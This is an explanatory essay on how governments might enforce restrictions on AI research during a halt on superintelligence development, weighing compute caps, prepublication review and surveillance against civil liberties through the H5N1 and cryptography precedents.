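# Enforcing limits on AI research and the cost to civil liberties

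## Why would a halt on AI development restrict research?

A halt on AI development is a government-enforced stop to building more capable general-purpose AI systems, possibly for decades. Most people who propose one fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want to postpone it until someone knows how to build it safely. The obvious way to enforce a halt is to limit the very large computer runs used to train new models. Some proposals also limit what scientists may study, share and publish, because a better method can let a small computer do what once required a large one. Limits on research affect speech, privacy and the freedom to work far more directly than limits on hardware.

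One such proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is drafted as a complete treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The proposal's argument for restricting research starts with simple arithmetic.

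### How a cap on computation erodes

Computation, algorithms and data are the three inputs that drive progress in AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The models that use the most computation have used about five times more of it each year. Algorithms include the design of the model and the procedure that trains it. Better algorithms can produce the same capability with fewer operations, and researchers call this saving algorithmic progress. They can also produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A cap on the size of training runs therefore limits computation while algorithms and data keep improving.

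The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may do a smaller run without asking permission.

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, in about 4.2 years. After that, developers could legally train a model that was illegal to train at the outset without triggering monitoring, which begins at 10^22 FLOP. The same trend would make the hardware limits ineffective. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. By its own figures,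 such a cluster, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, needs two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22.

Regulators could keep up with the trend by lowering the thresholds threefold every year, but these would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. So their case for restricting research rests partly on civil liberties, because intruding on a limited number of specialists now could avoid intruding on everyone with a computer later. They also worry that the computation required could drop suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about 7.2-fold, roughly two years of average progress in one step. An approach unlike present-day deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

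The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about the same rate by measuring the falling price of running openly available models. Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

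A December 2025 post from MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looks at how fast later developers reproduce an existing capability with less computation, which is the quantity that matters for a cap. Its overall estimate is about twentyfold a year, with a range from 2 to 200. One critic objected that two wastefully trained models drove the result. A rerun without them gave 16-fold to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection, still thought the method overstated the rate, and agreed that threefold was too low. The choice of rate changes the timetable a good deal:

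| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10^24 FLOP to shrink to 10^22 | Time for one halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 3.6 months |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 2.8 months |

Even the slower rows may overstate the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past gains to a couple of innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. At very small scales, around 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware delivered over the same period. Progress might therefore fall below its historical rate if large training runs were banned. But chips also keep getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at 1.3-fold a year, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, the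 money needed for a given capability falls nearly fourfold annually. It seems hard to dispute that a fixed cap weakens as methods improve, though nobody knows exactly when it would stop working.

### What the draft agreement restricts

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. It names four kinds of work:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the computation it requires
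- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP thresholds
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article gives no figure for "significantly" or "dramatically". The ban reads more broadly in the commentary, where it would cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train".

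A new international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, would classify this restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the authority review it. Prohibited research must stop. Governments must also not assist or encourage prohibited research, and the draft lists funding, supervising, teaching and publishing among the forms of assistance, so even a lecture could break the rules.

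The draft would still allow work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This exemption protects someone who trains a known type of model to read X-rays. Someone who invents a better way to train that model is less clearly protected, because the same method may well work on a chatbot.

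The authority's Research Controls division, which has a representative from each member country, may also reinterpret or modify the definition of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work. Researchers may ask the division for rulings. In urgent cases, the authority's director-general can change these boundaries immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can list future discoveries in advance, but it also means that a researcher could begin a project legally and find it prohibited a month later.

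To enforce the restrictions, Article IX would have each country assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and run a secure channel for people who come across a restricted result by accident. To reassure one another, the United States and China could interview researchers, place auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitor the employment status of people who used to work on restricted topics. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would also have officials monitor those people's "whereabouts". The draft leaves penalties to each country, though a footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

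No government has adopted the agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a gradual route instead, and its first stage, well before any treaty, includes tracking AI research inside the United States and China.

Some governments and legislators moved towards the general aim in 2026 without taking up the research rules. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* by Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls. The same month, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence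 Act*, contains no separate rule on research or publication.

### How many people the rules would reach

The burden on civil liberties depends heavily on how many people the rules cover, which could range from hundreds to tens of millions. The people whom a company would trust to lead the development of a frontier model probably number only in the hundreds. To estimate the technical staff of leading AI companies, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six prominent models. They got 2,708, and rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and chip companies employ around a million. Tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI; one popular online course in machine learning has had 4.8 million students.

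In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) settles on tens of thousands of people as a reasonable overall figure. This seems fair for those who can advance the frontier today, but less obviously right for a ban that has to last decades, because new students learn the skills every year and the frontier gets easier to reach as computers improve. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Watching software raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people, but software is much easier to copy and hide.

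### Four instruments and three yardsticks

A government can enforce research restrictions at several points between a scientist's training and a finished paper. Researcher licensing applies before any work starts, and allows only people approved by the state to do a given kind of research. Under communications monitoring, officials or their software collect or read researchers' messages, files, code or contacts to detect forbidden work while it is going on. Classification makes it an offence to share certain information with people who lack clearance, whether in a journal or in conversation. Prepublication review requires researchers to submit their work to an authority that can delay, alter or block it before the public sees it.

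Existing plans for a halt use some of these instruments more than others. Scher lists 28 candidate measures, including prepublication review of controlled research, monitoring software on researchers' work devices and interception of communications by intelligence agencies. Scher also cites the American law that makes nuclear weapons designs secret by default as a precedent for keeping AI algorithms from spreading. The list does not include licences for individual researchers. The closest measures are the monitoring of researchers' employment in Article IX and the "tracking personnel" that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes among its interventions.

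We can compare instruments by their intrusiveness, effectiveness and openness to abuse. Intrusiveness is how much an instrument restricts speech, privacy and work, and for how many people. It includes the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or research because they fear scrutiny or punishment. Effectiveness is how much the instrument would slow algorithmic progress, which depends on whom it has to stop. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. A duty to submit papers for review might restrain a company quite well but have no effect on a secret military laboratory. Openness to abuse is how easily officials could use the instrument for purposes other than the halt, such as the political repression and suppression of legitimate research that Scher warns about. An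 instrument can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so one that imposes a light burden under honest officials may still be easy for dishonest ones to abuse.

### A test case

A hypothetical doctoral student rents eight AI chips and, after some weeks of small experiments, finds a method that halves the computation needed to train a general-purpose model. The student has no connection to an AI company, discusses the idea with a supervisor and a few friends over ordinary messaging services, and intends to publish it.

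The scale of the student's experiment is realistic. According to Scher, his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett analyzed the innovations that went into two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The student could still be wrong about the discovery's value, since many ideas that work in small experiments work less well in large ones. If the method does hold up, halving the computation is worth about 7.6 months of progress at the threefold yearly rate (log 2 / log 3 of a year). Seven such discoveries, if their effects multiplied, would cut the required computation 128-fold, so a model that once required computation at the prohibited threshold could be trained below the monitored one.

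Limits on hardware would barely affect this student. Eight H100s are half of what the draft allows outside monitored facilities, and they would have to run for about two weeks to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which a training run needs approval. Chips rented from a large cloud company would be in a monitored building, but runs this small would still not need approval. Only the research rules could stop the method from spreading. Whether Article VIII bans it depends on whether a halving counts as a "dramatic" reduction, and the commentary suggests that it does. If so, the student could report the find through the channel for accidental discoveries but could not publish it, and the supervisor could not lawfully help to develop it further.

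## How does mandatory prepublication review work?

To stop the student's method from spreading, a government could require every AI researcher to send papers to an official reviewer before publishing them. The rule would have to specify who must submit papers, what sort of work triggers a review, who judges it, how long the review may take, and where an author can appeal. The United States has two different systems that could serve as models. One requires review for people who have handled state secrets. The other covers dual-use biology, meaning research with legitimate aims whose results could also help someone do serious harm. This second system is the closer match for AI research because it applies to scientists doing ordinary unclassified work. But the government has mostly run it by giving advice or attaching conditions to grants, so it is a weaker precedent for mandatory review than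 people tend to assume.

### The steps of a review

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) contains the most detailed procedure for biology. President Trump set the policy aside by executive order in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, but its steps are still a useful model.

The scientist who leads the project first checks the planned work against a set of dangerous organisms and toxins and a set of worrying experimental outcomes. If the project might match both, the scientist tells the federal agency that would fund it. A committee of at least five people at the university then checks the scientist's judgement. The committee has 30 days after its review to report to the agency. If it finds that the project is covered, it has 90 days from that finding to submit a plan for limiting the risks.

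The agency makes the final decision, and the experiments cannot begin until it approves the plan. For pathogens that could cause a pandemic, the agency must first consult a panel whose members do not report to the head of the office funding the work. If a dangerous result turns up unexpectedly during a project, the scientist must stop and go through the same process. A researcher who disagrees with the committee can appeal inside the university.

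Publication is governed only indirectly, through conditions the approved plan can set on how researchers communicate their results. Researchers must meet these conditions because their grant depends on it. Most of the review therefore happens before there is a manuscript.

Even so, the procedure confused the people who would have had to run it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's aims but found key terms undefined, and worried that two universities could read the same text differently. Those in charge "literally don't know how to apply this", according to one discussion. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so they were not a representative sample, but the complaint is easy to believe.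 The terms "significantly" and "dramatically" in the draft AI agreement would cause the same trouble, and AI reviewers would have no equivalent of the named organisms that biologists can start from.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it killed an estimated 60% of those it did infect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier had already sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*,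 when the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to read them.

The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, describes the recommendations as "non-binding", so the authors and journals were free to ignore them.

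The editors agreed to consider the cuts only if the full results still reached the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The government began looking for a secure way to give the details only to people with suitable credentials, but had not found one by the end of March 2012.

The cuts also created a legal problem. Export laws restrict technical information that could help someone build a weapon, but they normally exempt basic research that scientists share freely. Once the two authors agreed to withhold details, their work no longer counted as freely shared, and American and Dutch export controls took effect, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). The controls made it harder to send the details to people who had a legitimate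 need for them.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought health officials could use the data to watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling", and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the mutations soon.

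These were nearly ideal conditions for careful review. The board had several months to consider two papers, met the authors in person and received a classified security briefing. Even so, a third of its voting members disagreed with the rest on whether one paper was dangerous. NSABB later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

The reasons for the reversal are also in dispute. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said a major factor was the lack of any practical way to share the details selectively, which left the board with an all-or-nothing choice. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused NIH officials of picking the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal. NIH replied that it had wanted the most rigorous review possible of the new data. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes, reported the exchange in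 *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Still, NIH had paid for the experiments and was responsible for the board's agenda, so it was badly placed to answer a charge of bias.

NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and Kawaoka's paper came out in May. Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which regarded sending the manuscript to *Science* as an export of weapons-related information under European Union rules. Publishing without a licence could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Fouchier first said he would submit the paper anyway, then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. *Science* published the study in June, six months after the board had first advised against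 printing it in full. The Dutch licence was the only compulsory check on publication in this case, and its only effect was to delay the paper.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). It argued that the rules exempted basic research and information already in the public domain, and that the second exemption applied because the methods were well known. The court ruled in September 2013 that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It added that judges should read exemptions strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

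In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The judges held that Fouchier had nothing to sue about because he had applied for a licence and received one. They did not decide whether the government was entitled to require a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that most people thought the requirement still applied, and that a scientist who wanted to contest it would have to sue before applying. An author therefore probably cannot both challenge the requirement and get a quick decision on a licence.

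The Dutch rules applied only to a list of named pathogens. Fouchier pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu that had infected 135 people in China that year, was not on the list, so he expected to publish similar work on it without a licence. He estimated that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need one.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first general rules in the week of the board's second vote. Its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) covered 15 organisms and toxins and seven types of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Agencies had to review the work they funded and agree on precautions with the researchers. If precautions were not enough, an agency could request "voluntary redaction", classify the research or withdraw the money. The policy did not let an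 agency forbid publication of an unclassified paper.

A companion policy in September 2014 required universities to identify such research themselves because, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), institutions know their own laboratories best. The next month, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, following the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Guidance issued in 2017 let agencies fund such work again after a special review, but only HHS ever set one up. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts this history, also notes that many of the rules bind only people who take federal money. It cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

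The 2024 policy merged these rules. In July 2026, the U.S. Government replaced it with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new approach depends on the possible consequences of the research rather than on a limited list of pathogens. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work on a biological agent that has, or is substantially likely to have, one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. Projects that only might fit this definition go to a single new review board, which should advise the funding agency within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

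The policy controls funding and experiments but does not set up a government review of manuscripts. In its one paragraph on publication, the U.S. Government suggests that journals "consider" closer review of risky papers and tells authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. However, to get a grant for borderline work, researchers must accept a plan that may include notifying publishers in advance and "other information sharing management". An agency could presumably use such a plan to keep details out of print. The government's summary page, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the policy as "not intended to impede" publication.

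A scientist whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The penalties for breaking the rules are heavy. Researchers and institutions can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance a material condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a dishonest certification could lead to a fraud case. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the rules.

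Scientists object mainly to the breadth of the definitions. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down several broadly defined categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant, asks what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. Delay is another problem. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept flagged projects on hold until the new board and guidance existed. Some had already been on hold for more than a year under instructions NIH issued in May and June 2025.

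An exemption in the 2026 policy still allows purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. This exemption is important for AI because it leaves most research that exists only as code outside the restrictions of the main American system for dual-use science.

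### People who signed a secrecy agreement

Review is compulsory for people who have worked in American intelligence. Every Central Intelligence Agency officer signs a secrecy agreement as a condition of employment, and the CIA's *Keeping Secrets Safe* describes the duty to protect secrets as lifelong. A board inside the agency reads what current and former staff write before they publish it. Unredacted's *SCOTUS Will Not Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) points out that the requirement covers even fiction related to their government work.

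The Supreme Court upheld an agreement requiring prepublication review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not base its case on any secret in the book, but the Court still awarded the government Snepp's earnings from it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022) relied on the ruling to defend the review system against a new challenge.

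The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed that challenge in April 2019 for Timothy Edgar and four other former intelligence and military personnel. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* alleged that the system exposes millions of people to punishment for speaking without approval, and that officials review tens of thousands of submissions a year. The plaintiffs lost in the lower courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022 (Knight Institute, *Edgar v. Haines*), so the system remains in place.

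Prepublication review has also grown far beyond its original size. At first it applied to a fairly small number of people with access to the most closely held secrets, according to the Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, reports that reviewers received fewer than 100 manuscripts a year early on and more than 3,000 by 2019, not counting articles and blog posts. It also cites a 2015 CIA overview in which the average reviewer gets through more than 736 pages a day. That leaves about 39 seconds a page in an eight-hour day, which may be enough to spot a familiar secret but is hardly enough to weigh a difficult case. In 2017 Congress told the intelligence agencies to update their rules, but Unredacted found that the 2016 instructions were still in use five years later.

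Reviewers who can delay a book can also favour some authors over others. Casey (2016), in the *Columbia Law Review*, warns that agencies may approve works that flatter them and suppress critical ones. The same suspicion arose again over the 2020 memoir of John Bolton, a former national security adviser.

People who work in intelligence accept prepublication review in exchange for a job and access to secrets. A government could make review a condition of employment for the few thousand technical staff at the leading AI companies. But a student who never asked for access to anything has made no such agreement, and American courts are much more suspicious of a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it occurs, when the speaker has not signed one.

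### What review would do to the student's paper

The student who halved the computation needed for training would fall outside both American systems, having signed no secrecy agreement and done no work covered by the biology rules. A similar condition on AI grants could still have some effect, because a university that depends on federal money might have to police everyone on campus. The 2026 biology policy already requires institutions with federal life sciences grants to check all their life sciences research, including projects funded by others. But someone who rents chips privately after leaving the university would not be covered. To cover everyone, a government would need a general law with penalties, which would look more like the Dutch export rules.

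An AI authority would also need a lower threshold for danger than biologists use. The NSABB favours open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near term, or unless the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify the risk. That standard would probably allow the student's method to be published, since halving the cost of training harms nobody on its own. The method matters to a halt because it adds to other improvements. The authority would therefore have to block papers for contributing to a cumulative effect, and a great many papers do so in some small way.

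If researchers submitted 20,000 papers a year of 15 pages each, two full-time reviewers working at the CIA's pace could read them all. Finding out whether the methods work would take far more resources, because small experiments often mislead. Testing every paper for two weeks on eight chips would require about 6,000 chips running all year. Officials could instead test only the most promising papers, but they would have to guess which ones those are, and a cautious official would tend to block whatever looked doubtful.

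The delay would hurt the student even if the answer was yes. Under the 2024 biology policy's time limits, the university could take about three months after its own finding to send in a risk plan, before the agency decided anything. Meanwhile, somebody else might find the same method. If the answer was no, the student would lose a publication and perhaps a thesis chapter, and any appeal would go to the university, whose funding was at stake.

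Withholding AI research would be easier in one respect than withholding bird flu research. The plan to withhold the H5N1 details collapsed because health laboratories around the world had a good reason to want them. During a halt, few people other than the inspectors who set the thresholds would have a legitimate use for a cheaper way to train general-purpose models, so officials could hold back the whole paper without an elaborate system for sharing it. Developers of permitted applications, such as X-ray software, would lose out because they might have used the method to train their own models more cheaply.

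Partial publication would probably work worse for AI than for virology. Repeating Fouchier's experiment takes a secure laboratory and dangerous materials, whereas a training method may fit into a few lines of code, and anyone with eight chips can test a guess. Skilled readers who learned from a summary that a change to a familiar procedure had halved the cost would know that the change was worth searching for, and might know where to look.

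All this assumes that the student submits the paper before telling anyone. Review can keep a manuscript out of a journal, but the author can still tell people the result. The student in the test case has already described the idea to a supervisor and several friends, and Fouchier announced his main finding in Malta before any reviewer saw the paper. He later stopped discussing the disputed details, so a legal duty can silence a law-abiding scientist with a reputation to protect. But van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that it sounded "a bit ridiculous" to need an export licence for a conference talk or an email. A review law that covered only papers would leave researchers free to share results in talks, emails and conversations, but a law that covered those too would be very hard to enforce without monitoring what researchers say to one another.

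If the student posted the code, a reviewer could order the student to delete it and a court could punish the student, but neither could recall the copies other people had made. A badly written law might even encourage early release. European export rules exempt information already in the public domain, and a similar exemption for AI would reward researchers who posted their work before anyone could object.

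Prepublication review would work best on researchers who obey the law, recognise the importance of what they have found and have not yet shared it. It could delay or prevent the wide circulation of a method, which is a real obstacle because AI researchers learn largely from published papers and code. It would do much less to restrain a company that never meant to publish. If the company's engineers found the same method and kept it as a trade secret, they would have no manuscript to submit, and the company could go on using the method.

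## What happened when governments tried to control cryptography research?

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret, is the closest precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms. The work needs little equipment, a result may fit on a few pages, and people often discover the same result independently. The same is true of the student's training method. The US government tried to hold back cryptography research from the late 1970s until the 1990s. It started again in 2026, this time with AI companies whose models had begun to find weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

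### The first controls

Until the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. Codes then required people to share a key in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system that let anyone use a code the NSA might be unable to break. RSA's strength comes from the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number.

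In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that its conferences and journals might be breaking arms export law, which treated technical information about cryptography as a munition. Journalists found out that Meyer worked for the NSA, though the agency denied prompting the letter.

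The letter had no legal force, but it frightened people. Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at Cornell. Stanford's lawyers worried about what would happen to the students if the government prosecuted, so Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him. At MIT, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper until lawyers approved it, and the copies went out in December after a delay of a few months.

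The government's next attempt did have legal force. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had tried to patent. The order forbade him to disclose his invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later admitted that it had been a mistake. Another secrecy order that spring covered a cheap voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, and lasted until October.

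Funding was another means of control. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would control what he could publish, and the foundation eventually paid.

### Voluntary review

Inman argued that open research could teach foreign governments to repair weak codes that the NSA was reading. He wanted some kind of review before publication. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to consider the idea, with Davida as a member.

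In February 1981, the group's report recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown a need for restraints and that they would weaken the protection of private data. Some cryptographers took part in the trial and others ignored it. The NSA asked for changes to only a small share of the papers it saw, so the scheme probably served mainly to give it early notice of what academics were doing.

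The limits of the scheme became obvious in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper describing new encryption methods designed to run fast in software. Xerox showed it to the NSA and agreed to withhold it when the agency objected to publication. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group. Nobody could withdraw it after that, and the government did not prosecute Gilmore.

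An earlier attempt to keep foreign research secret also failed. In 1987 the US Patent Office issued a secrecy order to Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret used to prove it. The three had already lectured on the method, and the government soon withdrew the order.

Secrecy lasted much longer when the discoverers agreed to it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out essentially the RSA system in 1973, but GCHQ revealed this only in 1997. In 1974 engineers at IBM found differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter the coded version. The NSA already knew of the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM did so for two decades, although two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Shamir, independently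 found the method and published it around 1990.

| Result | Who held it back | How it became public | Delay to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-type encryption | GCHQ, from 1973 | MIT found it independently in 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, from 1974 | Academics found it independently around 1990 | About 16 years |
| Davida's device | US government, April 1978 | The government lifted its order in June 1978 | About 2 months |
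| Merkle's ciphers | Xerox, at the NSA's request, 1989 | Gilmore posted a leaked copy that year | Under a year |

These four cases are too few to establish a rule, and we only hear about secrets that eventually came out. Still, the NSA got by far the longest delay from a company that cooperated without being ordered to. Even that delay ended when outsiders found the result independently.

### The retreat from export controls

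Export rules affected far more people than the attempts to restrict papers. A key is the number that unlocks a coded message, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allowed about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one such key in eight days using his institute's computers. Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys, which would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long to break by the same method.

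Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators considered charges for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. The export rules applied to software but not to printed books, so Zimmermann published the program's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version to make a legal foreign edition.

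In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls strongly while government agencies held spare keys. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and that the administration abandoned it after companies and security researchers objected. In 1996 the government took most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 it dropped most remaining limits on retail and open-source products. By then a court had treated source code as protected speech, foreign firms were selling strong encryption, and online commerce depended on it.

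The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. For most of the 1990s, people outside the United States who used American browsers often had weak encryption, and many manufacturers sold one weak product everywhere because it was simpler. The damage outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites fall back on the short "export-grade" keys that their software still supported. The controls did not stop the research, which grew from a few people in the 1970s into a large academic field.

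### AI models find weaknesses

The second episode stayed secret for months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

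*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the public first learned, within a single week, of the pauses in AI cryptography research. On 30 November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had kept its models away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. On 3 December, The New York Times added that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

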